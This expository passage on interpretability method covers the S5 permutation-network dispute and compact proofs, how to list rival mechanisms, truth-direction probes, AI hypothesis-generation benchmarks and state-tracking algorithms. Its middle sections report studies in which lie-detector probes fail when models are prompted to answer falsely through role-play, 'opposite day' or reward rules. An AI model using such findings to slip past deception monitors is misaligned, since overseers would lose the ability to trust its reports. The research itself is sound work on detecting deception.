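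The other evidence for matrices also fits the coset explanation. The 25 coset tests check whether ab sends each item to each place, and their results are the entries of the permutation matrix for ab. The coset explanation therefore also leads us to expect that someone can recover that matrix from the neurons' outputs, and that removing it ruins performance. The values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 in the example add up to zero, and any L or R whose values add up to zero is a combination of entries from the standard matrices.

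Stander and colleagues also looked for evidence that only their explanation could account for. The matrix explanation gave no reason to expect the grouping by coset. Chughtai and colleagues had seen coset clusters in a plot of the input weights, but the plotting method is partly random and they were unsure whether the clusters meant anything. Stander and colleagues also saw evidence in the fact that the network's loss fell when they replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which makes a negative sum positive instead of zero. In the coset explanation, this helps because a single neuron can then detect every mismatch.

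But Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024) that these interventions have much the same effects in a network that cannot use cosets. They trained networks on addition modulo 53, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 53. Because 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are itself and the one containing only zero, so it has no useful cosets. The table shows average accuracy after each intervention.

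| Intervention | S₅ (Stander and colleagues) | Addition modulo 53 (Wu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap L and R | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of L or R | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with an average of +1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

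Replacing ReLU with the absolute value also lowered the loss in both cases. Wu and colleagues explain this without cosets. ReLU(s) equals s/2 + |s|/2. If the s/2 terms cancel out across the neurons, only the |s|/2 terms affect the logits, so using |s| instead roughly doubles the logits. If the network already gives the right answers, this raises the probability it assigns to them, which lowers the loss.

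The interventions did test the coset explanation, which would have been in doubt if reversing both signs had ruined the network's performance. But passing these tests did little to favour cosets over other mechanisms. Running the same tests on a network for which the explanation had to be false showed this, and researchers can run that check even before they have thought of a specific rival.

### The structure both teams had missed

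Wu and colleagues began with the matrix explanation and asked which combinations of matrix entries each neuron uses. The answer is easiest to picture with three items. If the corners of an equilateral triangle are labeled 1, 2 and 3, each of the six permutations corresponds to rotating the triangle, reflecting it or leaving it alone. A 2 × 2 matrix can carry out each of these, always moving corners onto corners. For five items, the standard 4 × 4 matrices move five equidistant points in four-dimensional space onto one another.

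Each neuron's weights depend on two of these points, v and w, and on a direction d. Apart from scaling, they are

L(a) = v · ρ(a)d,
R(b) = −d · ρ(b)w,
U(c) = −v · ρ(c)w,

where the dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. L(a) turns out to be the position, measured along d, of whichever point a sends to v. R(b) is minus the position of the point to which b sends w. The two cancel if these are the same point, which means that ab sends w to v. This is the coset test again, and 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 are possible positions of the five points along d.

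Under the formulas, L and R are also combinations of matrix entries, as Chughtai and colleagues had found, so both teams had described the input weights correctly. Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's L or R has both properties only if it has this structure of points and directions.

Neither team had worked out how the neurons fit together. In the networks that Wu and colleagues could explain, every pair of points has at least one neuron, and all the neurons for a given set of points share the same d. As a result, a candidate's logit depends only on how the candidate differs from the right answer, and the right answer's margin is the same for all 14,400 inputs.

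The new explanation also explains why Chughtai and colleagues found that networks learned one of S₅'s two irreducible representations made of 4 × 4 matrices much more often than the other. Wu and colleagues calculated that the matrices of the more common representation can rearrange a set of five points, while those of the less common one need a set of at least ten. Covering every pair of points therefore takes 25 neurons for the more common representation and 100 for the other.

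### Turning explanations into compact proofs

Wu and colleagues needed a way to judge the three explanations that did not depend on which one seemed most convincing. They used compact proofs, a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), which had tried it on small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. The researcher writes a program that uses a network's weights and an explanation of them to calculate an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. The guarantee must hold even if the explanation is wrong, so a bad explanation can lower the guaranteed accuracy but not invalidate it.

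Trying every input gives the exact accuracy without any explanation. An explanation is useful here only if it lets the program reach a good guarantee faster. For the permutation networks, the program works as follows:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate how far the right answer leads the best wrong answer in the idealised network.
3. Calculate the most that the differences between the real and idealised networks could reduce this lead.
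4. Count the inputs for which the lead is larger than the possible reduction.

If the right answer leads by 10 in the idealised network and the differences can reduce that lead by at most 6, the real network must also answer correctly. If they could reduce it by 12, the program counts the input as a failure, although the real network may still answer correctly. Under Wu and colleagues' explanation, the lead is the same for every input, so the second step requires only one run of the idealised network.

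They trained 100 networks on S₅. Trying every input took 2.20 seconds on average, and the program based on their explanation took 0.75 seconds. The program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks, but it guaranteed nothing for roughly half of them.

The earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee for any network. A program based on the coset explanation always returned a guarantee of 0% because it had to assume the worst case. The explanation specifies when L and R cancel but not how large their sum is otherwise, and it barely constrains the output weights. The matrix explanation did not specify how the neurons carry out the multiplication.

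A guarantee of 0% is weak evidence against an explanation because, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, the program's estimate may have been more pessimistic than necessary. A tight guarantee is much stronger evidence for an explanation, because it shows that the idealised network is close enough to the real one to account for its answers. However, another explanation that led to the same idealised weights would get the same guarantee. The 0.75 seconds excludes the time needed to find the points and directions in each network.

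When Wu and colleagues inspected the networks, they found that 45 of the 100 did not fit their explanation. In some, d varied between neurons, and in others some pairs of points were missing. Among the remaining 55, the average guarantee was 91.7%. Yet all 100 networks, including the 45 whose full mechanism nobody had worked out, had the patterns that had led the first two teams to matrices and cosets.

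### Later work, and the limits of a small network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, use this dispute to argue that interpretability needs agreed criteria for choosing between explanations, and they consider compact proofs a promising way to apply several of them. Jaburi also worked on the study by Wu and colleagues. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the two original mechanisms mutually inconsistent. That is a fair description of the proposed steps, but the observations behind them were compatible. Grigsby, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Transformers Learn the Language of Coxeter Groups?*, cite the dispute as a reminder that even experts disagree about what a model has learned.

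Other researchers have approached the problem by studying the training process. Stander and colleagues could not explain why each neuron settles on a single irreducible representation, since most subgroups involve several. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, proved that training leads to this result in a closely related network, for any finite group. They also proved that the input and output weights become aligned, much as Wu and colleagues had measured. But their network squares each sum instead of applying ReLU, and it trains on every pair. Their theorem also does not establish that the weights come from a finite set of points, the property that produces the cosets. Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, extended this kind of analysis to longer sequences and found that networks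 learn the most important representations first.

It is unclear how well compact proofs scale beyond small networks. Gross and colleagues found that small errors with no obvious pattern build up from one part of a network to the next, which weakens the guarantee. Even for the permutation networks, Wu and colleagues could not obtain a meaningful guarantee about the loss, which depends on the network's confidence as well as its answers. Their explanation also fit fewer networks for another group, the 60 even permutations of five items, where 78% of the networks did not fit.

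The permutation task also gave all three teams advantages that are rare elsewhere. They could test every input, they knew the right answer to each, and mathematicians had already worked out the subgroups and representations of S₅. Language models that keep track of shuffled objects also have to combine permutations, but nobody can run them on every possible prompt. The dispute shows that careful researchers can confirm an incomplete explanation even when they can check every input, though it doesn't show how often explanations of such language models are wrong.

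## How to list rival mechanisms

Neither of the first two teams had listed the explanation that best fitted the permutation networks. Researchers can only test mechanisms they have thought of, and no procedure is sure to find the right one. But rival mechanisms tend to come from a few sources, and checking each source before running an experiment takes little effort.

### Where rivals come from

People have often already solved the network's task, sometimes in several ways, and each solution can suggest a mechanism. The matrix and coset explanations of the permutation networks both came from group theory, which studies such operations. Someone who wants to explain how a network adds numbers could start with column addition, looking up sums in a memorised table, and turning a dial.

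The network's architecture shortens the list, because some algorithms need steps that the network cannot perform. In most language models, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, point out that the activations at "The" in "The earth is round" contain nothing about the rest of the sentence, so the model cannot have judged at that token whether the statement is true. Architecture can also reveal a gap in an explanation. The claim that the permutation networks multiply matrices had such a gap, because their neurons only add.

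A network may get the right answers by an easier method than the one the researcher has in mind. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." A model could judge this by counting, but with only two cities it can just check both facts. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes could separate true from false two-city statements about as early as they could for simple facts, but could do so only in later layers for lists of five or six cities. This suggests that the model checked the facts without counting when the list was short enough. Memorisation is the extreme case, as with the direct link from Dallas to Austin.

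Another rival is a concept that happens to occur alongside the one the researcher named. Levinstein and Herrmann describe a classifier trained on pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand. It may learn to recognise the grass instead of the cows, and then label a cow on a beach as a camel. To find such rivals, a researcher can check what else the positive training examples have in common.

A network may also contain information that it does not use. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone whose uncle is always wrong about whether a stock will rise. This person can make accurate forecasts by reversing the uncle's advice, but the uncle does not believe those forecasts and keeps buying the wrong stocks. Similarly, the probe in the adding network read i + j from a disconnected unit, whose value the network did not use.

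A researcher may study the right behaviour but explain it with the wrong unit, such as a single neuron where the network uses a pattern across many. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis too. They describe recordings from the prefrontal cortex in which researchers could still read the details of a task from the population of neurons after leaving out those that responded selectively to the details. Individual sparse autoencoder features may also be the wrong unit. Hu and colleagues cite work in which these features changed between training runs, while the subspaces they occupied (the sets of directions taken together) stayed much the same.

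Several of these rivals may be true at once, so the list should include mixtures. It should also include two explanations that are not mechanisms: the result may be an artefact of the method, or it may be due to chance. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) warns that measuring probabilities instead of logits can change which parts of a network rank as most important. Chance belongs on the list because anyone who examines hundreds of attention heads should expect a few to stand out by luck.

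### Does a direction represent truth?

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) claimed that large enough language models represent the truth or falsehood of factual statements along a direction in activation space. Many people hope this is right, because such a direction could reveal when a model asserts something it represents as false.

Marks and Tegmark wrote simple statements from templates, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", and ran them through the LLaMA-2 models. Activation patching showed them where to look. They copied activations from a prompt that places Toronto in Canada into one that places Chicago there, and watched whether the model's verdict moved from "FALSE" to "TRUE". Besides the activations at the city's name and at the very end of the prompt, the ones that mattered were at the end of the statement. They then calculated the direction there by subtracting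 one average from another:

θ = (average activation for true statements) − (average activation for false statements).

A statement scores highly if its activation lies far along θ. In the larger models, the probes transferred well between subjects. Probes trained only on number comparisons were more than 95% accurate at labelling translations of Spanish words.

A few months earlier, Levinstein and Herrmann had listed eleven other properties that a truth probe might have found. They included "true and contains no negation", "true and commonly believed", and "believed by person X". Those suggestions and the ones that followed fall into five main groups:

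| What the direction might represent instead | A test that would separate it from truth |
|---|---|
| How likely the text is | Statements that are true but unlikely, or false but likely |
| Wording or topic, such as the presence of "not" | Negated statements, and statements about another subject |
| What a speaker would assert in this context | True answers in a context that calls for false ones |
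| Truth, but in a form the model does not use | Changing activations along the direction and observing the output |
| Only one kind of truth, with other directions for other kinds | Training on one kind of statement and testing on another |

**Likelihood.** Language models learn to predict text, so the direction might represent how likely the text is rather than whether it is true. Marks and Tegmark found that truth and the probability LLaMA-2-70B gave to the text had a correlation of 0.85 for the statements about cities and 0.95 for the Spanish translations. For negated statements, the correlation was −0.63 for cities and −0.89 for translations. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, even though "France" makes the statement false.

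Besides their truth probes, Marks and Tegmark trained probes to tell likely from unlikely endings in text that states no facts. The likelihood probes did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be unlikely, while the truth probes did well on many of those datasets. Likelihood alone therefore cannot explain the truth probes' performance.

A later test also counts against likelihood as the explanation for probes trained on Marks and Tegmark's statements. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B a scoring rule that rewards false answers, along with examples of such answers. This made the false answer to the next question more likely than the true one. They measured probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true answer above a random false one. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a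 probe that ranks every pair backwards scores 0. Two of the probes trained on Marks and Tegmark's statements scored 0.98 and 1.00. Likelihood remains a serious rival explanation for other lie detectors, one of which scored 0.40.

**Negation and wording.** Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell's truth probe on a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters. At the last layer, the probe labelled scientific facts with 83% accuracy, but their negated versions with only 41%. Adding those facts and negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to just 53%.

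Levinstein and Herrmann had similar trouble with a method that needs no labels. It looks for a probe whose probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1, as they should if the probe reads truth. Their probes met the condition by detecting the word "not". At the last layer, they gave affirmative statements an average of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, whatever the facts, and their accuracy was 55%. More cleverly designed training might prevent this particular failure, but the condition could not single out truth anyway. For any statement x,

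P(x is true and commonly believed) + P(x is false or not commonly believed) = 1,

and the same holds with any other property in place of "commonly believed".

A truth probe that scores below 50% on negated statements has learned something other than truth. Marks and Tegmark suggest that it might be close association, since Paris is associated with France whether or not the sentence contains "not". Poulis and colleagues found a pattern that fits this in Llama 3.1 8B. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on simple affirmative statements classified new ones almost perfectly but got nearly all negated ones wrong. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both. A researcher who tested only one layer could therefore have concluded either that the probes detect truth or that they detect association, depending on the layer.

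Depth does not explain Levinstein and Herrmann's failures, however, because they probed layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that success depends more on the language model than on the probe. According to Poulis and colleagues, that study found strong generalisation across simple logical changes such as negation, though any AUROC above 0.5 counted as success.

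Wording could still have helped the probes in some less obvious way. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests this by training a classifier on the words alone, without a language model. After training on statements about cities and their negations, the classifier got 50% of negated Spanish translations right, no better than guessing. Marks and Tegmark's probes had scored 96% and 99% on the same test.

A direction that seems to represent truth may instead represent what a speaker would assert. The two usually go together, because most text that sounds like a factual statement comes from someone who means it. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that cleanly divided correct from incorrect answers to yes-or-no questions. To separate truth from assertion, they told the model that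 it was "opposite day". After this instruction and two example exchanges, the incorrect answers lay further towards the "factual" end of the direction.

They then trained a new probe that included opposite-day examples, so that it had to find a direction that stayed the same. The new probe worked under the opposite-day instruction but failed under role-play. In a conversation where the model appeared to claim consciousness, the probe's scores for questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" reversed, while its scores for basic science stayed about the same.

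*Not One Belief* (2026) reports a related result from ordinary question answering. A probe fitted at the first turn of a dialogue with Qwen2.5-7B and left unchanged followed whichever answer the model kept after the user spoke again. The probe may read what the model is going to assert, or it may read what the model assesses as true, in which case the user's remark changed that assessment.

The tests by von Klinski and colleagues are harder to reconcile with a truth direction. In one, the model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The researchers compared a correct answer in the wrong brackets, "(13)", with a wrong answer in the right brackets, "[11]". The two probes trained on Marks and Tegmark's statements scored 0.07 and 0.11, so they nearly always ranked the wrong answer higher. They apparently responded to whether the answer was what the context called for.

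The researchers trained another probe, adding questions that the model was told to answer incorrectly. It scored 1.00 on this test, as expected after such training. Role-play provides better evidence, because both true and false answers followed a prompt such as "You are a staunch flat-earther." The new probe scored 0.98 on role-play, and the two older ones scored 0.61 and 0.89.

Marks and Tegmark added a direction θ to the activations of false statements and subtracted it from those of true ones, then had the model label each statement true or false. On their scale, 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model gave the wrong label as confidently as it normally gives the right one. For LLaMA-2-13B, a direction learned from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85 when added and 0.97 when subtracted. The model therefore uses something that lies along this direction.

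It is less clear that this something is truth. In the same experiment, a direction learned from likely and unlikely text scored 0.70 and 0.54, and Marks and Tegmark could not fully explain why. The test statements were all Spanish translations, whose likelihood and truth had a correlation of 0.95. Negated translations would have separated likelihood from truth much better.

A model can have both a general truth direction and directions specific to one kind of truth. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Each probe worked well on the other four kinds but not on flattery, where the model changes its answer to agree with a user (AUROC about 0.55). A single probe trained on all the data did well on everything, which suggests that the model has a general truth direction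 despite those failures. When the researchers removed the general directions from the activations, they found others that worked for one kind of truth and hardly at all for the rest.

Ying and colleagues also tested whether Llama 3.1 8B uses these directions. They shifted its activations along each one while it compared a right and a wrong answer to each of 1,024 factual questions. Directions for one kind of truth increased the ratio of the right answer's probability to the wrong one's by about 5% on average, while the general direction reduced it by about 7%. The general direction may therefore carry information that a probe can read but the model does not use, though Ying and colleagues also suggest that it performed badly because it mixes factual truth with flattery. Marks and Tegmark's experiment does not contradict this, since their models were judging whether statements were true, and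 a model might use a direction for one task but not another.

Likelihood and the word "not" are poor explanations of the best probes, then, but the simple claim does not hold either, because what counts as "true" along a given direction can depend on the layer, the kind of statement and the role the model is playing. Another of Levinstein and Herrmann's rival explanations, that a probe detects what is commonly believed, has hardly been tested. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed" with simple, uncontroversial statements. Doing so would require many statements that most people get wrong and the model gets right, as well as confidence that the labels are correct.

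### Judging whether the list is complete

One way to ensure a complete list is to divide the possibilities logically. "The direction represents truth" and "the direction does not represent truth" cover every possibility, but the second makes no specific prediction. A useful division is based on a few yes-or-no questions whose answers would each change the expected result of an experiment.

Hu and colleagues describe an example from neuroscience. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neural activity on both sides of its motor cortex predicts the movement. The activity might depend on one side alone, both sides might maintain it independently, or each side might need the other. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, the normal pattern soon returned, but when they silenced both, it did not return before the wait ended. The experimenters concluded that either side can maintain the activity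 and that one can restore the other, which combines parts of two of these hypotheses.

Two questions would have allowed for that answer: can one side maintain the activity alone, and does one side influence the other? The answers can combine in four ways. The experimenters found that the answer to both was yes. If both answers were no, the activity would depend on some other part of the brain, a possibility the original list left out.

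The labels in a dataset can also leave out possibilities. A probe trained on "true" and "false" has to place every statement between the two, even one like "France is hexagonal". *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a third label, "neither".

For a large network, no set of questions is likely to cover every mechanism in useful detail, which is why Railsback's advice to include "none of the above" matters. The entry makes no prediction, so no experiment can exclude it. But it becomes more probable when the other entries fail. Suppose a researcher gives "none of these" a 10% chance, and an experiment then produces a result that had a probability of only 1% under every named hypothesis. If the experiment had five possible results, the researcher might guess that this one had a probability of 20% under "none of these". The chance that the answer is missing from the list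 is then

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.69.

The 20% is a guess, so the 69% is rough, but the researcher should clearly stop choosing between the named hypotheses and look for another.

Von Klinski and colleagues suspected that likelihood, the beliefs of the role being played, and obedience to instructions explained why lie detectors fail in role-play, and they built a test for each. One detector reads the model's activations as it answers the question "Did you lie?" On Gemma 4 31B, this detector passed all three tests almost perfectly, yet it scored 0.17 when true and false answers followed a role-play prompt. None of the three explanations accounts for that score, and the researchers concluded that other confounding factors probably remain. They could notice this only because they had kept a test that was not designed around any one rival explanation.

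It also helps to ask people who expect the claim to be false. Levinstein and Herrmann doubted that existing probes detect belief, and they thought to test the probes on negated statements and listed many alternative explanations. Marks and Tegmark, who were more hopeful, added negated statements to their own datasets and got a better probe as a result. Lan and colleagues want to make such exchanges routine through a public platform where researchers would post criticisms, failed replications and partial results that don't amount to a paper. Critics have blind spots too, and two opposed camps can overlook the same thing, as the first two permutation teams did.

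### How well AI systems generate hypotheses

AI systems can produce a hundred hypotheses in the time a person takes to write three. Two recent projects provide partial evidence of the quality of those hypotheses, though neither measures exactly what a researcher needs when listing rival mechanisms.

*From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (Xie, Long and colleagues, 2026) introduces the benchmark MechHypoBench. Real scientific data rarely come with a known mechanism, so the researchers took mechanisms from 244 papers in 14 fields, turned them into equations, and applied the equations to conditions recorded in 150 unrelated real datasets. They also disguised the terminology so that an AI system could not simply recall the source paper. In each of 300 tasks, the system analyses part of the resulting data and explains in words how the outcome arises.

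To grade the explanation, a separate language model reads it without seeing the data and predicts what happens when one condition changes. It might have to say whether a reaction produces more, less or the same of some chemical when the concentration rises and everything else stays fixed. The score is the percentage of predictions that match the true mechanism. Codex, a coding agent, did best when running GPT-5.6 Sol with a library of scientific guides:

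| Explanation given to the grader | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| True mechanism, with equations | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| True mechanism, in words only | 87.6% | 82.9% |
| Best AI system's hypothesis | 64.9% | 50.8% |
| Mismatched mechanism | 38.1% | 39.9% |
| No explanation | 16.7% | 16.8% |

The other general-purpose agents scored between 28% and 34% on the hard tasks, which was lower than the score for a mismatched mechanism. Their scores were low partly because the researchers graded missing or invalid answers as if the system had given no explanation. Systems designed for scientific discovery did no better than Codex with the same underlying model.

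Xie and colleagues also tried two kinds of help on 40 of the tasks. Giving the agents summaries of how the outcome varied with each condition raised scores by 10 percentage points, although the summaries contained no new data. Telling the agents to keep careful records of their findings, including what might disprove them, raised scores by only about 2 points. The agents had apparently overlooked useful patterns in the data, and keeping better records did not fix that. However, the benchmark rewards one good explanation, and an AI system that usually misses the right mechanism on its first attempt might still include it in a list of ten. The benchmark also has no data from inside a neural network.

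*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name built for interpretability research. It searches a database of about 13,000 studies of AI mechanisms, proposes hypotheses, and then designs and runs experiments to test them. The researchers compared it with Claude Code, a general coding agent, and an earlier system called AI Scientist. Using the same language model, each system generated ten hypotheses in each of four areas, and another model scored them for novelty, impact and testability. Mechanist received the highest ratings, but these reflect an AI judge's opinion of the proposals and don't establish that any of them is correct.

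A second measurement, of how much the hypotheses differ, is more relevant to listing rivals. The researchers represented 140 hypotheses per area as points in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together, and calculated their average distance from the centre. Without the database of studies, the hypotheses were less spread out, and adding more stopped helping sooner. This suggests that a model without the database tends to repeat its ideas. But the hypotheses were responses to broad requests, such as to improve the safety of language models, and not alternative explanations of one result. Two hypotheses can also be worded very differently and still predict the same measurements.

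Mechanist did well on a test of how skillfully it investigates one hypothesis at a time. It was given only the central claims of 16 interpretability papers, and it designed and ran its own experiments to test them. Human experts gave it 83% for experimental design and 92% for execution, and it beat Claude Code by roughly 9 to 13 percentage points across four such measures.

One of Mechanist's discoveries shows why rival mechanisms matter even when the experiments are competent. Mechanist studied questions in which a person, James, wrongly believes that the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles. A model should answer "New Jersey" when asked where the final is, and "Los Angeles" when asked where James thinks it is. In a small model, Pythia-1B, blanking one attention head reduced accuracy on the belief questions from 86% to 34%. Blanking three others reduced accuracy on the factual questions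 from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on the belief questions to 100%. Blanking random heads changed little. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model has separate heads for the two kinds of belief.

The same results could occur even if no head tracked beliefs. The first head might copy an answer that appears earlier in the prompt, and the other three might favour what the model learned in training. Copying would give "Los Angeles", which is the right answer to the question about James but the wrong answer to the question about the final. A researcher could distinguish the two explanations with prompts that mention Los Angeles without saying anyone believes the final is there. If the first head copies, blanking it should change the answers to those prompts too.

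## Deriving a different prediction from each rival

The hypothesis that a language model "keeps track" of a changing situation predicts that the model will answer questions about the situation correctly, but any working mechanism would produce correct answers. To tell mechanisms apart, a researcher has to describe each one in enough detail to calculate what probing or patching should show at a given layer. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, did this for four algorithms. They call each algorithm's predicted pattern of measurements its signature.

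Their models read a series of up to 100 shuffles, or permutations, and output the objects' current order after each one. The one-layer networks that led to the matrix and coset explanations combined only two permutations. Tracking shuffles is an artificial task, but David Barrington proved in 1986 that doing it for five objects is as hard as a large family of other problems, including evaluating logical expressions.

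### Four ways to follow a shuffle

Let a₁, a₂ and so on be the permutations, and let the state sₜ be the order of the objects after the first t permutations. The model has activations at every token position, and each layer can move information from earlier positions to later ones.

The sequential algorithm applies one permutation per layer. Position 1 starts with s₁, which equals a₁. In layer 1, position 2 fetches s₁ and combines it with a₂ to get s₂. In layer 2, position 3 fetches s₂ and combines it with a₃ to get s₃, and so on.

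The parallel algorithm finds every state in a fixed number of layers, however long the sequence is. Such a method exists for three objects, whose permutations correspond to the rotations and reflections of a triangle. The network can count the reflections and add up the rotations, reversing the sign of any rotation that follows an odd number of reflections. Attention heads can add up contributions from all earlier positions at once. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for five objects. According to *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that the number of layers a transformer needs for problems of this kind grows with the logarithm of the sequence length.

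The associative algorithm combines neighbouring blocks. With eight permutations, layer 1 forms the products a₁a₂, a₃a₄, a₅a₆ and a₇a₈. Layer 2 combines these into two products of four, and layer 3 forms the product of all eight. The grouping doesn't change the answer, because (a₁a₂)(a₃a₄) equals a₁a₂a₃a₄. Every position does this at the same time, so after layer l each position holds the product of the last 2ˡ permutations, or of all of them if there are fewer. A sequence of 100 needs seven layers, since 2⁷ is 128.

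The parity-associative algorithm first finds the parity of the sequence, which is odd if the sequence contains an odd number of odd permutations (those that take an odd number of swaps). A network can count these in a few layers. Knowing the parity rules out half of the possible orders, leaving three of six for three objects, or 60 of 120 for five. The network then finds the correct order among those left by combining blocks. Li and colleagues knew of no earlier proposal for this algorithm, and their description of how the blocks combine is deliberately vague.

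### From algorithm to signature

One half of each signature comes from prefix patching. The researcher takes two sequences that differ only in their first permutation, a₁, and runs the model on the second. After a chosen layer, they overwrite the activations at positions 1 to t with those from the first sequence and check whether the final answer changes to the first sequence's answer. It changes only if those positions still hold information about a₁ that the rest of the computation uses.

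Suppose there are eight permutations. Under the sequential algorithm, position 4 holds s₄ after layer 3, and everything later depends on a₁ only through s₄. Overwriting positions 1 to 3 therefore does nothing, while overwriting positions 1 to 4 restores the answer. The prefix that must be overwritten to restore the answer grows by one position with each layer (1, 2, 3, 4). Under the associative algorithm, the effect of a₁ passes through position 2 after layer 1, position 4 after layer 2 and position 8 after layer 3, so the prefix doubles with each layer (1, 2, 4, 8). The two predictions first differ after layer 2, where the prefix is three positions long under the sequential algorithm and four under the associative one.

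Under the parallel algorithm, overwriting a short prefix is enough to have an effect until the layer where the computation finishes. From that layer on, the last position already holds the information required, so only overwriting the whole sequence has an effect.

The prediction for the parity-associative algorithm depends on the pair of sequences. If their final states have the same parity, the prefix that must be patched doubles in length, as in the associative algorithm. If the parities differ, the last position contains the wrong parity after the first few layers, so restoring the answer requires patching the whole sequence. Averaged over both kinds of pair, the prediction includes a middle region where patching restores the answer about half the time.

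For the other half of the signature, the researcher trains two probes at each layer, one to read the state sₜ from the activations at position t and another to read only its parity. The table lists the predictions for each algorithm. Its last column gives the share of states in a sequence of length 100 that a probe should be able to read at layer 6.

| Algorithm | Prefix needed to restore the answer | States the probe can read | Parity the probe can read | States at layer 6 |
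|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | One position longer per layer | About one more per layer | Rises with the states, or stays unreadable | About 6% |
| Parallel | Short, then the whole sequence | All, from a fixed layer | All, from a fixed layer | 100%, if finished |
| Associative | Doubles with each layer | Double with each layer | Rises with the states, or stays unreadable | About 64% |
| Parity-associative | Doubles if parities match; otherwise the whole sequence after a few layers | Double with each layer | All, from a fixed early layer | About 64% |

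The percentages leave out lucky guesses. With three objects, a probe with no information about a state gets it right one time in six. Its expected accuracy at layer 6 is therefore 6% + 94%/6, or about 22%, under the sequential algorithm, and 64% + 36%/6 = 70% under the associative one. If the probe can also read the parity, only three orders remain possible, and its expected accuracy under the associative algorithm rises to 64% + 36%/3 = 76%. With five objects, guessing adds less than one percentage point in each case.

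The shape of the curve across layers matters more than the value at any one layer. The share of states a probe can read should grow linearly under the sequential algorithm, whatever its speed, but double with each layer under the associative algorithm. Many of Li and colleagues' experiments used a 12-layer model. If it applied one permutation per layer, it could complete only about 12 of the 100 states, so a model that gets nearly all of them right cannot be using that version of the sequential algorithm. A more serious rival would somehow apply nine permutations per layer, enough to finish in 12 layers. A probe could then read about 54% of states at layer 6, close to the 64% that the associative algorithm predicts, but it could also read about 27% at layer 3, where the associative algorithm predicts 8%.

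### Two algorithms in different training runs

Li and colleagues generated a million sequences of 100 permutations for three objects and for five, trained on 90% of them and kept the rest for analysis. Most experiments started with Pythia-160M, a small language model already trained on ordinary text. The researchers also used GPT-2 models and Pythia models of other sizes, and trained some from random weights.

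They found no evidence of the sequential or parallel algorithms. With both three and five objects, some models had the associative signature and others had the parity-associative one. Sometimes two runs that differed only in the order of the training data had different signatures. Each model was classified the same way under probing as under patching.

Separating pairs of sequences by whether their parities matched gave the clearest contrast. In associative models, the necessary prefix grew in the same way for both groups. In parity-associative models, it grew gradually for matching pairs but jumped to the whole sequence at around layers 3 to 5 for mismatched pairs. Probes of the parity-associative models for three objects also gave the correct state a probability of about one third from roughly layer 2, as expected if they can read only the parity.

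Li and colleagues then looked for attention heads that could do the counting. They scored each head by how often it attended significantly more to odd permutations than to even ones across sequences of different lengths. The highest score in a parity-associative model was 90% for three objects and 84% for five. In the associative models, no head scored above 6%.

The two kinds of model also made different mistakes. Li and colleagues measured the sequence length at which accuracy first fell below 98%. In associative models, accuracy on the state and on its parity fell at the same length. Parity-associative models still got the parity right at lengths where they no longer got the state right, and they generally did worse on long sequences. In one experiment, the researchers trained five GPT-2 models on the first 10 permutations of each sequence, then 25, 50 and 100. All five learned to track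 25 permutations, but the three parity-associative models, unlike the two associative ones, could not extend to 50.

The difference appeared early in training. Associative models learned states and parities together, while parity-associative models learned parities for the whole sequence before they learned to track long sequences of states. Li and colleagues could therefore sort models by their accuracy after 10,000 training steps, without patching or probing them. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two types. Pythia models tended to be associative if they had been pretrained on text and parity-associative if they had not.

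Li and colleagues could also influence which type a model became. When they first trained models to report only the parity of a sequence, the models went on to become parity-associative, including Pythia models that would otherwise have become associative. When they started with random weights and first trained models to predict the next item in documents with topic-like statistical patterns, all the models became associative. Training on random documents did not change the split between the two types. We would expect the parity result if the parity-associative algorithm builds on a separate ability to count odd permutations. The effect of the topic documents is harder to explain, because nothing in the description of the associative algorithm suggests that they should favor it.

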